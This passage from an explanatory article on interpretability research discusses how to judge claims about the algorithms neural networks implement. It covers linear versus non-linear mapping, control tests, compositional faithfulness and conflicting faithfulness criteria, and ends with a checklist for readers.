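Most researchers instead allow linear maps. One justification is that the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so a neuron can compute a quantity that lies along a fixed direction with one such sum. It is unclear how the original network could use a quantity that takes a further deep network to extract. In the matching-pairs experiment, the non-linear map had ten layers, while the network had only three.

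The evidence for linear maps is suggestive but incomplete. As the largest language model in the study learned its task, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned some of the task too. Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn the intuition favoring linear maps into a formal argument, and they cite evidence that networks encode some quantities non-linearly, including Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on circles of numbers. A linear map also doesn't prevent the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, because swapping along a diagonal is a linear operation.

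Another safeguard is to test the map on new inputs, because a map that has memorized a table of answers should fail on inputs outside the table. The new inputs have to differ enough from the training inputs. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps did well on unseen sentences but failed when the test sentences used names absent from the maps' training data. An algorithm based on the order of names should work for any names, so this failure counts against the mapping.

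Researchers can also apply the same method to an untrained network. If it finds the algorithm there too, finding it in the trained network is weak evidence about what training produced. Scrambled labels, which Eftekharizadeh used to test models' explanations, provide a similar control.

### Two approaches from 2026

Gauderis and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call compositional faithfulness. The explanation of each component has to contain enough information to reconstruct what that component does, to within a chosen tolerance. Describing a component as "a mathematical function" would be true but too vague to meet this standard. Among the explanations that meet it, they prefer the shortest.

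This would rule out many vague explanations, but some problems remain. Gauderis and colleagues argue that reconstructing every component also recovers the behaviour of the whole. That is true if the reconstructions are exact, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that small errors can build up from one component to the next. Gauderis and colleagues also propose restructuring a network into simpler parts before explaining it, without changing its overall function. Someone would still have to check that the simpler parts correspond to steps in the original network.

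*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines why tests disagree about explanations that pick out the parts of an input responsible for a particular output. One test keeps only the selected parts and checks whether the output stays the same. Another deletes them and checks whether the output changes. If a film review contains several words of praise, any of which would be enough for a model to call it positive, an explanation that selects only one of them passes the first test and fails the second. The paper proves that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

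It concludes that the word "faithful" leaves several choices open, including what the explanation claims, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. Whoever runs the test has to justify these choices for the intended use. The same seems to be true for tests of descriptions of a network's steps.

### Checking a published claim

A reader can use the following checks on a claim about why a network's answers are right:

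1. List the properties of the network that the argument assumes, such as numbers placed on circles, and look for evidence of each one in the trained network.
2. Check that the correct answer follows from those properties for every input the claim covers. Pay attention to awkward cases, such as numbers on opposite sides of a circle.
3. Find out how much of the network the argument leaves out, and whether that remainder could change an answer. Researchers can try every input if there are few enough, or use a compact proof.
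4. See whether the argument also accounts for the network's mistakes, if it makes any.

A claim about the steps a network takes needs different evidence:

1. Check that the claim specifies a level of detail, names the intermediate quantities, and says where in the network each one should be.
2. Think of another procedure that would give the same outputs, and look for an intervention on which the two disagree. The early interventions on permutation networks were weak evidence for cosets because they had similar effects on networks without any.
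3. Look for swaps between many different inputs, covering every intermediate quantity in the description. The researchers should also have run the described steps in sequence, so that errors had a chance to build up.
4. Ask how complicated the mapping between description and network is. It should work on new kinds of input and fail on an untrained network.
5. Check that the part in question matters when the network runs normally. If swapping one direction changes the answer but swapping the whole layer doesn't, the effect may come from a dormant route.
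6. Look for interventions chosen at random as well as those chosen to test the hypothesis, since they can reveal a route that every proposed description leaves out.
7. If the steps come from a replacement model, look for the same interventions on the original. Similar Jacobians are useful additional evidence.
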